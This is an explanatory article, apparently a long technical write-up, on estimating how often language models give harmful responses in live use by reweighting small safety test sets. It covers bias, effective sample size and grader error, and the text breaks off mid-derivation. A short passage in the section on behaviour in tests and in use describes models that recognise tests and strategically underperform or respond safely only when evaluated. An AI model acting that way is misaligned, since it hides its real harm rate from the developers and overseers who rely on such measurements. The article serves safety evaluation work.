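# Estimating rare-harm rates by reweighting small safety test sets: bias and effective sample size

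## What is being estimated, and how reweighting works

Reweighting is a statistical way to estimate how often an AI model responds harmfully in everyday use, based on tests with prompts that do not resemble everyday use. A prompt is the text a person gives to a language model such as ChatGPT. A safety test set is a collection of prompts, often a few hundred or a few thousand, on which a developer runs a model and counts the bad responses. To reweight the result, an analyst weights each test prompt by how common its kind is among real users, then computes a weighted failure rate instead of a simple one. Survey statisticians have long done the same with samples that contain too many of some people and too few of others. Reweighting is difficult when harm is rare because the estimate can then depend on one or two prompts.

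### Why a test set's failure rate is not a live rate

Developers rarely fill safety tests with typical prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes test suites across the industry as mixes of synthetic, handwritten and real prompts chosen for being difficult, severe or adversarial. This makes sense because a modern model handles nearly all ordinary requests acceptably, so a test made of them would produce almost no failures to learn from. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test set built around cases the company's existing models were not yet handling well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic.

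Williams and colleagues at OpenAI show how large the gap can be. For GPT-5.4, they compare failure rates on "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, with the rates they later measured in ChatGPT traffic.

| Type of harmful content | Failure rate on challenging prompts | Rate in live traffic, per response |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% |
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% |
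| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% |

The test rate is about 330 times the live rate for harassment, more than 1,200 times for violence, and about 60 times for sexual content, so no single conversion factor would correct all three. Sexual content is also the most common of the four categories in live traffic but only the third most common on the test. The test can also underestimate the live rate. It found no failures for non-violent wrongdoing, while users encountered about 11 per 100,000 responses.

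Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a clean test result puts no upper limit on live harm unless someone adds an assumption linking test prompts to live ones. All the harm might come from a type of prompt that users send constantly but the test set almost never includes. Kaur also compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries represent ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble the deliberate attacks that are also part of live traffic.

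### Notation

Live traffic means the prompts or conversations that a deployed model receives. Let p(x) be the share of live traffic that consists of prompt x, and let q(x) be the share of x in the test distribution, from which the test prompts are treated as drawn. A handpicked test set is not actually drawn at random, so q is a modelling device that represents the prompts the same selection process would produce if the developer ran it many times.

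The label h equals 1 if the model's response is harmful and 0 if it is not. In practice a person or an automated grader assigns it, and the formulas below take the grader to be right. (Models usually respond with some randomness, so one prompt can lead to harm on one run and not on the next. Nothing changes in what follows if h(x) stands for the probability of harm on prompt x.) The harm rate μ is the average of h over live traffic:

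μ = Σ p(x) h(x)

where the sum runs over all possible prompts. The importance weight of a prompt is

w(x) = p(x) / q(x).

A weight of 5 means that the prompt is five times as common in live traffic as in the test distribution, and a weight of 0.02 that it is fifty times rarer. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) inside the sum for μ gives the identity on which everything rests:

μ = Σ q(x) w(x) h(x)

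The identity expresses the live harm rate, which the analyst wants to estimate, as an average over the test distribution, which the analyst can sample. It requires one condition, coverage of traffic, which means that q(x) is above zero for every live prompt that can lead to harm.

This technique is called importance sampling, and statisticians mostly use it with a q they choose themselves. Over-representing dangerous prompts can improve the estimate. Llorente and Martino (2026), in *Optimality in importance sampling*, show that with exact weights and a quantity that is never negative, the best q samples each point in proportion to its contribution to the answer. For a harm rate, this would mean a test set made up entirely of prompts that lead to harm, in proportion to how common each is in live traffic. Nobody can build such a set without already knowing the answer. The builders of real safety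 test sets choose prompts for other purposes, so the resulting q may suit the calculation well or very badly. Owen (2018), in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, says that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

### Two estimates

Suppose the test set has n prompts, with weights w₁ to wₙ and labels h₁ to hₙ. The plain weighted estimate follows the identity directly:

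plain weighted estimate = (w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ) / n

The self-normalised estimate has the same numerator and divides by the sum of the weights instead:

self-normalised estimate = (w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Survey statisticians call these the Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek estimators. Exact weights average 1 over the test distribution, because Σ q(x) w(x) = Σ p(x) = 1, so the two denominators nearly agree in a large test set but may differ noticeably in a small one.

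The usual reason for dividing by the sum of the weights is that the analyst knows them only up to a constant. For instance, the analyst may know that medical questions are five times as over-represented in a test set as coding questions without knowing either weight. If every weight is too large by some unknown factor c, the plain weighted estimate is also too large by c. In the self-normalised estimate, c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Llorente and Martino describe the step as using the sampled weights twice, once to estimate the numerator and once to estimate the missing constant, and note that in many real applications no other importance-sampling estimate is available.

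Self-normalising is also useful when the normalising constant is known. The self-normalised estimate is a weighted average of zeros and ones, so it lies between 0 and 1. The plain weighted estimate can exceed 1. For example, if ten test prompts include one harmful item of weight 30, the estimated harm rate is 30/10, or 300%.

### Where the weights come from

No one has a formula for p(x), the probability that a user sends exactly the prompt x, so analysts approximate the weights. Two approaches are common.

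The simpler approach sorts prompts into categories and gives each prompt a weight equal to its category's share of live traffic divided by that category's share of the test set. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, recommends a version of this. It multiplies the share of a category's test prompts that a model fails to refuse by the category's prevalence in WildChat, a public dataset of ChatGPT conversations. Adding these products over all categories gives exactly the reweighted rate with category weights. For Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the paper uses refusal rates of 97.8% on self-harm prompts and 95.1% on hate and toxicity. With prevalences of 0.05% and 0.14%, the estimated frequencies of non-refusal are about 1 and 7 per 100,000 queries. The two categories' non-refusal rates differ by a factor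 of about two, and their estimated exposure by a factor of about six.

Weighting by category assumes that the test prompts within each category resemble the live ones, which is often doubtful. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and reports that a new version of GPT-5 met the company's standard in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide. Multiplying the 9% that fell short by 0.05% gives 4.5 failures per 100,000 messages. But OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to draw out bad responses, so the 9% is probably too high for typical messages on the subject, and the estimate of 4.5 is probably too high as well. Weighting by category corrects for how often the topic comes up, but not for the selection of hard cases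 within it.

A classifier can work at a finer grain. The analyst pools test prompts with a sample of live prompts and trains a classifier to tell which pile each came from. With n_test test prompts and n_live live ones, the expected numbers of prompts like x in the two piles are n_test × q(x) and n_live × p(x). The odds that such a prompt is live are the ratio of these numbers, and a correction for the sizes of the piles leaves the weight:

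w(x) = [probability that x is live / probability that x is from the test set] × (n_test / n_live)

With 1,000 test prompts and 10,000 live ones, a prompt that the classifier rates as equally likely to be either has odds of 1 and a weight of 0.1. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) uses this formula for a different task, detecting anomalies in shifting data, and swaps the letters so that Q is the distribution of interest. It also clips the weights at their 5th and 95th percentiles, since a few huge weights would otherwise dominate. Omitting the factor n_test / n_live doesn't change the self-normalised estimate, where it cancels, but makes the plain weighted estimate wrong by that factor.

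The classifier works poorly when test prompts look so unlike live ones that it separates them almost perfectly. It then gives nearly every test prompt a weight close to zero, and the remaining weights depend on the few prompts it could not classify confidently. Kaur's comparison suggests that some public benchmarks may differ this much from ordinary traffic. Under either approach, errors in the weights directly cause errors in the estimated harm rate.

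### Two worked examples

In Example A, a test set has 500 sensitive prompts and 500 ordinary ones, but only 1% of live traffic is sensitive. The model responds harmfully to 2% of sensitive prompts and never to ordinary ones, so the true harm rate in live traffic is 1% of 2%, or 0.02%.

The category shares give a sensitive prompt a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and an ordinary one a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. A typical run of the test produces about 10 harmful items, all sensitive, for a raw failure rate of 1%. The weights of those items add up to 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, and the weights of the whole set add up to 500 × 0.02 + 500 × 1.98 = 1,000. The self-normalised estimate is 0.2/1,000 = 0.02%, which matches the true rate and is one fiftieth of the raw one. The plain weighted estimate is the same because the weights add up to n, as they always do when they use the exact shares of each category in the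 test set and every category is present.

In Example B, the test set has only 200 prompts and under-represents the dangerous type. Each test prompt has a 1% chance of being this type, which makes up 30% of live traffic. Only this type leads to harm, and it does so 1% of the time, so the true harm rate is 0.3%. A prompt of this type has weight 0.30/0.01 = 30, and any other prompt has weight 0.70/0.99 = 0.707.

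A test set contains two prompts of the dangerous type on average, but the number varies by chance, and the sum of the weights varies with it. Suppose a test set contains only one, and it leads to harm. The plain weighted estimate is 30/200, or 15%. The weights sum to about 170.7, so the self-normalised estimate is 30/170.7, or 17.6%. The two estimates no longer agree, and both are roughly fifty times too high.

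### Bias, variance and consistency

The bias of an estimate is its average over many repeated test sets minus the true rate. Its variance measures how widely the estimate scatters across those test sets. An estimate is consistent if it converges to the true rate as the test set grows. LLorente and Martino report that, with exact weights and full coverage of traffic, the plain weighted estimate is unbiased, while the self-normalised one is biased but consistent.

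When harm is rare, an unbiased method can still give poor estimates from individual test sets. In Example B, about 98 in 100 test sets contain no harmful item, so the plain weighted estimate is zero. Nearly all the others contain exactly one, which makes the estimate 15%. The average over all test sets is 0.3%, the true rate, but no single test set gives an estimate close to that.

### Reweighting prompts and reweighting responses

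The importance weights discussed here apply to prompts and correct for a test set that differs from live traffic. Importance weights can also be applied to responses, which does not correct for that difference but helps estimate how likely a model is to produce a rare bad response to a given prompt. A researcher holds the prompt fixed, samples responses from a second model, perhaps one modified to misbehave more often, and weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second. A researcher with access to both models can compute these probabilities, because a language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text. The probabilities of prompts have to be estimated from data, because prompts come from people. The two kinds of reweighting can be combined, and both differ from sampling live traffic directly.

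As future work, Williams and colleagues propose a method close to prompt reweighting, in which a sample of real conversations is skewed towards those likely to go wrong and the estimate is then corrected for the skew. Four kinds of evidence bear on how well such corrections work for rare harms. Mathematical results are exact, but only under assumptions, such as known weights, that a real test set may not meet. In simulations, the researcher sets the true rate and can measure how far each estimate is from it. Experiments with language models use actual responses instead of invented data and compare the estimate with a direct count. Measurements on live traffic come closest to the quantity of interest, but the "true" rate there is also an estimate. The live rates that Williams and colleagues report, for example, come from an automated grader that labelled a filtered sample of ChatGPT conversations.

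## When the reweighted estimate converges to the live rate

An estimate that misses badly in one small test set may still be right in the long run. Under certain conditions the self-normalised estimate is, and the proof is short. Dividing its numerator and denominator by n turns it into a ratio of two averages:

self-normalised estimate = [(w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ) / n] / [(w₁ + … + wₙ) / n]

By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent draws approaches its expected value. The average in the numerator approaches Σ q(x) w(x) h(x) = μ, and the average in the denominator approaches Σ q(x) w(x) = Σ p(x) = 1, so the ratio approaches μ.

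The proof sets no limit on how large the weights may be, but their size affects the speed of convergence. Pournaderi (2026) analyzes this effect in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, which studies a method that uses the same ratio to attach error guarantees to a model's predictions. If the average squared weight is finite, the typical error shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. If extreme weights are common enough to make that average infinite, convergence is slower. For one such case, the theory predicts an error that shrinks like 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many prompts. The spread in Pournaderi's simulations shrank at close to that rate. Weights based on a fixed list of categories can't be this extreme, provided that every category has a nonzero probability in the test distribution.

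The draws have to be independent. If a test set grows by rewording the same fifty prompts, the estimate will not converge to anything useful. The proof also assumes that the test distribution covers live traffic, the weights are right, the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and the labels are correct. When one of these four assumptions fails, the estimate usually still converges, but to the wrong number.

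Suppose the analyst in Example A believes that sensitive prompts make up 2% of live traffic, when the true share is 1%. The estimate then converges to 0.04% instead of 0.02%. A million test prompts would give a very precise estimate of 0.04%. This error differs from the bias from dividing by a sum that varies by chance. That bias is present even when every assumption holds, but it disappears as n grows.

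### Coverage of traffic

The condition given earlier, that q is positive for every live prompt that can lead to harm, is enough for the plain weighted estimate. Owen points out that the self-normalised estimate needs q to be positive for every live prompt, including the harmless ones, because they count towards the denominator.

Suppose a share a of live traffic cannot appear in the test set. The average weight then approaches 1 − a, and the self-normalised estimate converges to the harm rate in the remaining traffic. The plain weighted estimate converges to μ minus the missing traffic's contribution to μ.

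Suppose a developer drops the ordinary prompts from Example A and tests 1,000 sensitive ones, of which about 20 lead to harm. Each prompt has weight 0.01/1 = 0.01. The plain weighted estimate is 20 × 0.01/1,000 = 0.02%, which is correct. The equal weights cancel in the self-normalised estimate, leaving 20/1,000 = 2%, a hundred times the true rate. This could easily happen, because many safety test sets consist entirely of difficult prompts. The plain estimate avoids the problem only because the analyst knows that sensitive prompts are 1% of traffic. If the test set leaves out the sensitive prompts instead, both estimates converge to zero.

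Coverage depends only on the prompts, so an analyst can partly check it without labelling any responses. If the weights are properly scaled, their average should be close to 1. A lower average suggests that the test distribution misses some live traffic, but it can also arise by chance. In Example B, about 13% of test sets contain no prompt of the dangerous type. Their average weight is 0.707, almost exactly what it would be if the test distribution excluded that type.

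The analyst can also search a sample of live prompts for ones that resemble nothing in the test set. This works for common types of prompt, but a type that makes up 1 in 100,000 live prompts has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000. For a severe harm, such a rare type may be the one that matters. Hennhöfer and Preisach, whose classifier-based weights the previous section described, assume sufficient overlap between the test and live distributions.

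### Errors in the weights

Let u(x) be the weight that the analyst actually uses for prompt x. The self-normalised estimate converges to

Σ q(x) u(x) h(x) / Σ q(x) u(x)

The reweighted estimate converges to the harm rate in a hypothetical stream of traffic where each prompt's share is proportional to q(x)u(x). Pournaderi calls this distribution the pseudo-target. A constant factor in the weights cancels, and so does any error unrelated to harm, such as giving cooking questions too much weight and travel questions too little when both are equally safe. The damaging errors fall mainly on the prompts that lead to harm.

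Wang and Goel (2026) prove in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* that if the true weights average 1, the error in the limiting rate is at most the average absolute error of the weights over the test distribution. This bound is too loose to be useful for rare harms. Doubling the assumed share of sensitive traffic in Example A changes each weight by 0.02, so the bound allows an error of 2 percentage points. The actual error is 0.02 percentage points, which is as large as the true rate. Rare-harm estimates depend on the relative error in a few weights, which barely affects an average over all the weights.

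**Weights learned from few examples.** Wang and Goel also describe how learned weights can fail completely. In their construction, a small region of prompts is much more common in live traffic than in the test distribution. Suppose it makes up 0.1% of test prompts and about 10% of live ones, so that its true weight is about 101. The analyst fits the weights to equal numbers of prompts from each source. If the live sample includes the region and the test sample misses it, no test prompt limits the region's weight. The fitted weight is then the largest the model allows, here 1,000, and every prompt outside the region gets a weight of zero. If the analyst applies these weights to the same test prompts, the self-normalised estimate is 0/0.

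Wang and Goel prove that the chance of this is at least 23% over a range of sample sizes, which in this example runs from 10 to just under 1,000 prompts per source. With 500 prompts from each source, the chance is about 61%. Their result is for weights fitted by least squares, but a classifier trained on the same data would also have no test prompts in the region to learn from.

When the weights come from a model of the right form and the samples are large, estimating the weights adds much less error and can even reduce it. Pournaderi simulated this with a simple one-variable shift and compared the variance of the reweighted estimate with its variance under exact weights.

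| How the weights were fitted | Change in variance |
|---|---|
| Separate test-type sample, live sample as large as the test set | +31% |
| The test set itself, live sample a quarter as large | +69% |
| The test set itself, live sample 16 times as large | −10% |

Fitted weights can do better than exact ones because they adjust for chance imbalances in the test set. If a set happens to contain too many prompts of some kind, the fitted weights for those prompts are lower. These simulations used an outcome with a 20% rate, so they don't show that the gain carries over to a harm with a 0.02% rate.

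**Uncertain category shares.** Weighting by category avoids the classifier but still requires an estimate of each category's share of live traffic. If an analyst estimates the sensitive share in Example A from 100 live prompts, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no sensitive prompts. The estimated weight is then zero, and so is the estimated harm rate, no matter how many test prompts there are.

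Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, found a related problem in prediction sets that should have contained the right answer 90% of the time. With 100 examples from each source, sets built with estimated class weights fell clearly short of 90%, although the weight estimates were right on average. To fix this, they put confidence limits on how often a classifier confuses each pair of classes and on how often it predicts each class in the new data, then keep the whole region of weights compatible with both. Computing a harm rate at the extremes of such a region would show how much the estimate depends on the weights.

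Weighting test prompts by coarse category makes the estimate converge to the sum, over categories, of each category's share of live traffic times the harm rate among its test prompts. This sum equals the live rate μ if the harm rate within each category is the same in the test set and in live traffic.

Suppose half of the sensitive test prompts in Example A are hard and lead to harm 3.9% of the time, and the other half are easy and lead to harm 0.1% of the time. Their average is the 2% harm rate in the example. If only 5% of sensitive prompts in live traffic are hard, the live harm rate is 0.29% for sensitive prompts and 0.0029% overall. The category-weighted estimate converges to 0.02%, about seven times too high. Splitting the category in two would fix this, but only if the analyst knows which prompts are hard and how common they are in live traffic. Splitting also leaves fewer test prompts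 in each category.

Analysts often cap, or "clip", large weights, accepting some bias in exchange for a steadier estimate. If the cap stays fixed as the test set grows, the bias remains. In Example B, capping the weight of 30 at 10 moves the limit of the self-normalised estimate from 0.3% to 0.125%. Capping at a percentile can be worse. The dangerous type makes up only 1% of test prompts, so the 95th percentile of the weights is 0.707, the weight of an ordinary prompt. Capping there gives every prompt the same weight, so the estimate converges to the raw failure rate of 0.01%, one-thirtieth of the true rate.

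Wang and Goel measure what a cap removes as 1 minus the average capped weight. For the cap of 10 this is 0.2, so the cap has discarded weight corresponding to 20% of live traffic. This figure doesn't measure the share of the harm in that 20%, which was two thirds in Example B.

### Behaviour in tests and in use

Reweighting assumes that a prompt is equally likely to lead to harm in a test and in live use. If the probabilities differ, the estimate converges to Σ p(x) h_test(x), where h_test(x) is the probability that prompt x leads to harm in a test. This is what the live harm rate would be if the model responded to users as it does to testers.

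The estimate can converge to the wrong rate if the model recognises tests. If it recognises 90% of the test prompts that would otherwise lead to harm and responds safely to them, the estimate converges to a tenth of the live rate. Kaur notes that models can strategically underperform on evaluations they detect, and argues that larger tests may not help, because a model that infers it is being tested may adopt a single policy for the whole evaluation. Every result then depends on that policy, and additional prompts can reveal no more than the policy does.

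A live model may also behave differently for mundane reasons, such as a different system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), access to tools, or a long preceding conversation. The analyst can in principle include all of this in the definition of x, which turns the difference in behaviour into a difference in traffic that weights can handle. But test sets rarely record this much, and weights based on the text of a single message won't capture it.

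Reweighting cannot correct for a model that recognizes tests and behaves differently in them. The weights adjust only for how common each prompt is, and a test set has no data on how much more often each prompt leads to harm in live use. If a model never causes harm under test, every label is zero, so any weighted average of the labels is also zero.

### Grader errors

So far we have assumed that the harm labels are correct. When harms are rare, false positives can make up most of the estimated rate, even if the grader is accurate.

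In Example A, an ordinary prompt has a weight of 1.98 and the weights sum to 1,000. If the grader wrongly marks one ordinary response as harmful, the estimate rises by 1.98/1,000, or about 0.2 percentage points, which is ten times the true rate. Missing a harmful response to a sensitive prompt lowers the estimate by only 0.002 percentage points, because sensitive prompts have a weight of 0.02. One false positive on an ordinary prompt therefore raises the estimate as much as 99 harmful responses to sensitive prompts.

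The standard correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let s be the grader's sensitivity, the share of harmful responses that it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses that it flags. The measured rate then converges to

measured rate = s × μ + f × (1 − μ)

and solving for μ gives

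corrected rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula for language models that grade other models' responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it with s and f estimated from a calibration set, meaning responses whose true labels are known.

Suppose the grader in Example A has a sensitivity s of 90% and a false-positive rate f of 0.1%. The measured rate converges to about 0.118%, about six times the true rate. With exact values of s and f, the correction returns the true rate of 0.02%. If the analyst instead uses 0.12% for f, the corrected rate is slightly below zero. The correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in f causes a large relative error in the result. Estimating f with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, half the true harm rate,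 would take about 100,000 correctly labelled harmless responses.

Published calibration sets are often far smaller. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a classifier was right on 91 of 94 negative examples, giving an estimated false-positive rate of 3.2%. The paper sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate is below that. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to film recommendations using only three labelled negative examples, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

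Low sensitivity causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that automated graders of AI agents that carry out transactions caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. In one case the grader flagged nothing, and the correction could not recover the true rate from that zero. A measured rate of 10% corresponded to a true rate of roughly 29% to 56%, depending on the values assumed for s and f.

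*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) suggests checking s − f before trusting a correction, because the estimate becomes unstable as this difference shrinks. That is good advice for common outcomes, but a high value isn't enough for rare ones. In Example A the difference is high, at 0.899, but the correction still fails unless the analyst knows f almost exactly.

Fiedler also tested whether error rates measured on one model's responses apply to another's. On biology questions, the difference s − f for one grader was 0.09 with answers from one model and 0.38 with answers from another. Reusing error rates across models there led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. A developer that calibrates a grader on last year's model and uses it on this year's runs the same risk.

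For a reweighted harm rate, s and f must also describe the grader's performance on live traffic. Sensitive prompts make up 1% of traffic in Example A but would make up half of an unweighted calibration set. The analyst can weight the calibration set the same way as the test set, or correct each category separately. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules. The paper gives the Rogan–Gladen formula as an optional correction to a reweighted rate, with error rates from a validation set of the same period. In production, the team leaves the main figure uncorrected and monitors the error rates over time.

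With a small test set, it is simpler to have people review every response that the grader flags. This takes a few dozen judgements and removes the false positives. It does not recover the harmful responses that the grader missed, but in Example A, missing 10% of the harmful responses would lower the estimate by 10%, which is minor compared with the other errors in this section.

### Checking against labelled live responses

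Unlabelled prompts can reveal gaps in coverage and some errors in the weights, but testing whether the model behaves the same way in use requires labelled live responses. In Pournaderi's formal test, the analyst scores a small random sample of live responses and the test set in the same way, then compares the distribution of live scores with the reweighted distribution of test-set scores. If the weights are right and the model behaves the same way in use as on the test set, the two distributions should agree up to chance. A clear disagreement shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which. Agreement does not prove that either is true. The power of the test depends mainly on the size of the smaller sample, which is usually the live one.

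When the harm is rare, such a test has few harmful responses to compare. In Example A, a random sample of 1,000 live responses contains no harmful ones about 82% of the time. Even if the model produced harmful responses ten times as often in use as in tests, the sample would contain none about 14% of the time. The analyst can instead compare more common measures, such as refusal rates or a graded severity score, which could well expose bad weights or a general change in behaviour. But a model could refuse equally often in both settings and still differ in the few responses that cause harm.

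The comparison can also miss grader errors. If the same automated grader scores both samples and makes the same mistakes on each, the two distributions agree even though both are wrong, so people have to label at least some of the live sample.

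## The bias from dividing by the sum of the weights

Even with exact weights, full coverage and correct labels, the self-normalised estimate is usually biased when the test set is finite. In *BR-SNIS*, Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues (2022) attribute this bias to dividing one random quantity by another, and warn that it can be significant in some applications. It can make an estimated harm rate too high or too low. The bias is usually tiny when the test set contains many prompts that lead to harm, but can be a large fraction of the rate when it contains few.

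### Why the average of a ratio is not the ratio of averages

Suppose a numerator is always 1, and its denominator is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half. The numerator and denominator both average 1, so the ratio of their averages is 1. But the ratio is either 2 or 0.67, so its average is 1.33. A denominator below its average raises the ratio more than one equally far above lowers it, so variation in the denominator pushes the average ratio up.

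The numerator can vary too. If it is 0 when the denominator is 0.5 and 2 when the denominator is 1.5, both still average 1, but the ratio is either 0 or 1.33, which averages 0.67. The average ratio is lower because large numerators now occur with large denominators.

The sum of the weights varies from one test set to the next, which pushes the average reweighted harm rate up. A harmful item also adds its weight to both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the average down. The direction of the bias depends on which effect is larger.

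### Deriving the bias

Let A be the average of w × h over the test set and B the average of w, so that the self-normalised estimate is A/B. Over repeated test sets, A averages μ and B averages 1. When B is close to 1, 1/B is approximately 1 − (B − 1) + (B − 1)². Multiplying this by A and dropping products of three or more small deviations gives

A/B ≈ μ + (A − μ) − μ(B − 1) − (A − μ)(B − 1) + μ(B − 1)²

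The second and third terms average zero. The fourth averages minus the covariance of A and B, and the fifth averages μ times the variance of B, so

average of A/B ≈ μ − Cov(A, B) + μ Var(B)

*Importance Sampling Methods for Bayesian Inference with Partitioned Data* (2022) applies the same second-order formula to a different importance-sampling estimate. The formula's two correction terms are the two effects from the toy example.

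Write E_q for an average over the test distribution. With n independent prompts, the covariance is (E_q[w²h] − μ)/n and the variance is (E_q[w²] − 1)/n. Substituting these, the terms without w² cancel and leave

bias ≈ −E_q[w²(h − μ)] / n

This is easier to interpret as an average over live traffic. Since w = p/q, multiplying q by w² gives p times w. E_q[w²] is therefore the average weight over live traffic, and E_q[w²h] is μ times the average weight over the live cases that lead to harm. Dividing the bias by μ gives the relative bias:

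relative bias ≈ (average weight over live traffic − average weight over live harmful cases) / n

The second term also has a direct explanation. Suppose a test set contains a harmful item of weight W. The weights of the other n − 1 items add up to n − 1 on average, so the expected denominator is n − 1 + W instead of n. A harmful item with a large weight therefore increases the denominator that its own weight is divided by.

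### Which way the bias goes

When a test set over-samples harm, the harmful cases have low weights and the bias is upward. Because the harmful cases' average weight can't be negative, the relative bias is at most the average weight over live traffic divided by n. This limit is roughly 1 divided by the Kish effective sample size, which measures how unequal the weights are (see the next section). With an effective sample size of 100, the upward bias is at most about 1% of the rate.

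When a test set under-samples harm, the harmful cases have high weights and the bias is usually downward. The effective sample size doesn't limit the size of this bias in a comparable way, because harmful cases are such a small part of live traffic that they barely affect its average weight, even if their weights are hundreds of times higher.

The average weight over live traffic is at least 1 and can be much higher. If harmful cases have a weight of 3 and the average weight over live traffic is 5, the bias is upward, even though the test set under-samples harm by a factor of three.

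### The bias in the two examples

Example A had exactly 500 sensitive and 500 ordinary prompts. If the developer fixes those numbers in advance, the sum of the weights is constant and there is no bias. Suppose instead that each of the 1,000 prompts has an independent 50% chance of being sensitive. The average weight over live traffic is 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 1.98 = 1.96, and every harmful case has a weight of 0.02. The relative bias is (1.96 − 0.02)/1,000, or about +0.2%. The average estimate is therefore 0.02004%, a negligible difference from the true rate of 0.02%.

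In Example B, the average weight over live traffic is 0.30 × 30 + 0.70 × 0.707 = 9.49, and every harmful case has a weight of 30. The relative bias is (9.49 − 30)/200, or about −10%.

Averaged over the labels, the estimate is 1% times the dangerous type's share of the total weight. That share depends only on how many of the 200 prompts are of the dangerous type. That number follows a binomial distribution, so we can check this example exactly.

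| Dangerous prompts in the test set | How often this happens | Their share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4% | 0% |
| 1 | 27.1% | 17.6% |
| 2 | 27.2% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 18.1% | 39.3% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 46.4% |
| 5 or more | 5.2% | 54% on average |

The true share is 30%, and a test set with the expected two dangerous prompts gives that share. But each additional dangerous prompt raises the share by less than the one before, so test sets with too many don't fully offset those with too few. The average share is 27.0%, which makes the average estimate 0.27% instead of 0.30%. The second-order formula works well here, giving 0.269%.

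The shares of the two types always add up to 100%, so any weight the dangerous type loses on average goes to the other prompts. If only the other prompts led to harm, the estimated harm rate from the same test set would be about 4% too high on average, because their average share would be 73% instead of 70%. When an analyst uses one test set to estimate the rates of several kinds of harm, some estimates can therefore be biased upward and others downward.

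The formula stops working when a single weight is comparable to n. Suppose the dangerous type makes up only 0.1% of test prompts in Example B, so its weight is 300. The formula then gives a relative bias of −105%, which is impossible for an estimate that can't be negative. Summing over the binomial distribution gives an average estimate of 0.126%, a bias of −58%. A result like −105% is still a useful warning that the test set is too small for its weights.

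### A small bias can hide a bad typical estimate

An analyst usually has only one test set, and in Example B that set has about a 98% chance of giving an estimate of zero. About 95% of the nonzero self-normalised estimates lie between 10% and 18%. The average of 0.27% therefore combines many zeros with a few estimates that are dozens of times too high.

Removing the bias would hardly help, since the unbiased plain estimate is also zero when a test set contains no harmful items. Corrections such as the jackknife, covered in a later section, can move the average estimate closer to the truth, but they still give zero for those test sets.

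The bias also becomes negligible at a much smaller sample size than the skew does. With 10,000 prompts in Example B, the bias is about 0.2% of the rate, but the expected number of harmful items is only one, and 37% of test sets still contain none.

Skew can be harder to spot when the test set contains some harmful responses. Suppose that in Example A ordinary prompts also lead to harm, once in 10,000 times. They make up 99% of live traffic, so this raises the harm rate by 0.0099 percentage points, to 0.0299%. About 95% of test sets contain no harmful response to an ordinary prompt. Those test sets still contain about ten harmful responses to sensitive prompts, but their estimates average 0.02%, a third below the true rate.

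The remaining 5% of test sets nearly always contain one harmful response to an ordinary prompt. Its weight of 1.98 adds about 0.2 percentage points, so the estimate is around 0.22%, about seven times the true rate. These overestimates nearly cancel the underestimates, so the relative bias is only +0.13%, even though nearly nine test sets in ten give an estimate below the true rate.

An estimate that is right on average can therefore be too low in most test sets. This tends to happen when part of the harm comes from prompts that have high weights but rarely lead to harm in a test. A developer who runs one test will probably see a rate that is too low but looks well supported because it is based on ten harmful items.

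### Bias compared with random error

The standard error is the typical size of the random scatter in an estimate. *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Methods*, a set of notes on sampling methods, derives the usual large-sample approximation for the self-normalised estimate:

standard error ≈ √(E_q[w²(h − μ)²] / n)

The standard error shrinks like 1/√n and the bias like 1/n, so using four times as many prompts halves the standard error and quarters the bias. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) note that the bias contributes a term of order 1/n² to the squared error, while the variance contributes one of order 1/n. The bias becomes negligible as n grows, but they caution that it may be far from negligible when n is small or moderate.

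Random error is over 60 times the bias in both examples. In Example A, the standard error is 0.0064 percentage points, or 32% of the true rate, and the bias is 0.2% of the true rate. In Example B, the exact standard deviation is 1.9 percentage points, more than six times the true rate, and the bias is 0.03 percentage points.

The gap has a general explanation. The plain weighted estimate equals the self-normalised estimate times B, the average weight, and it averages μ. It follows that

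bias = −Cov(self-normalised estimate, B)

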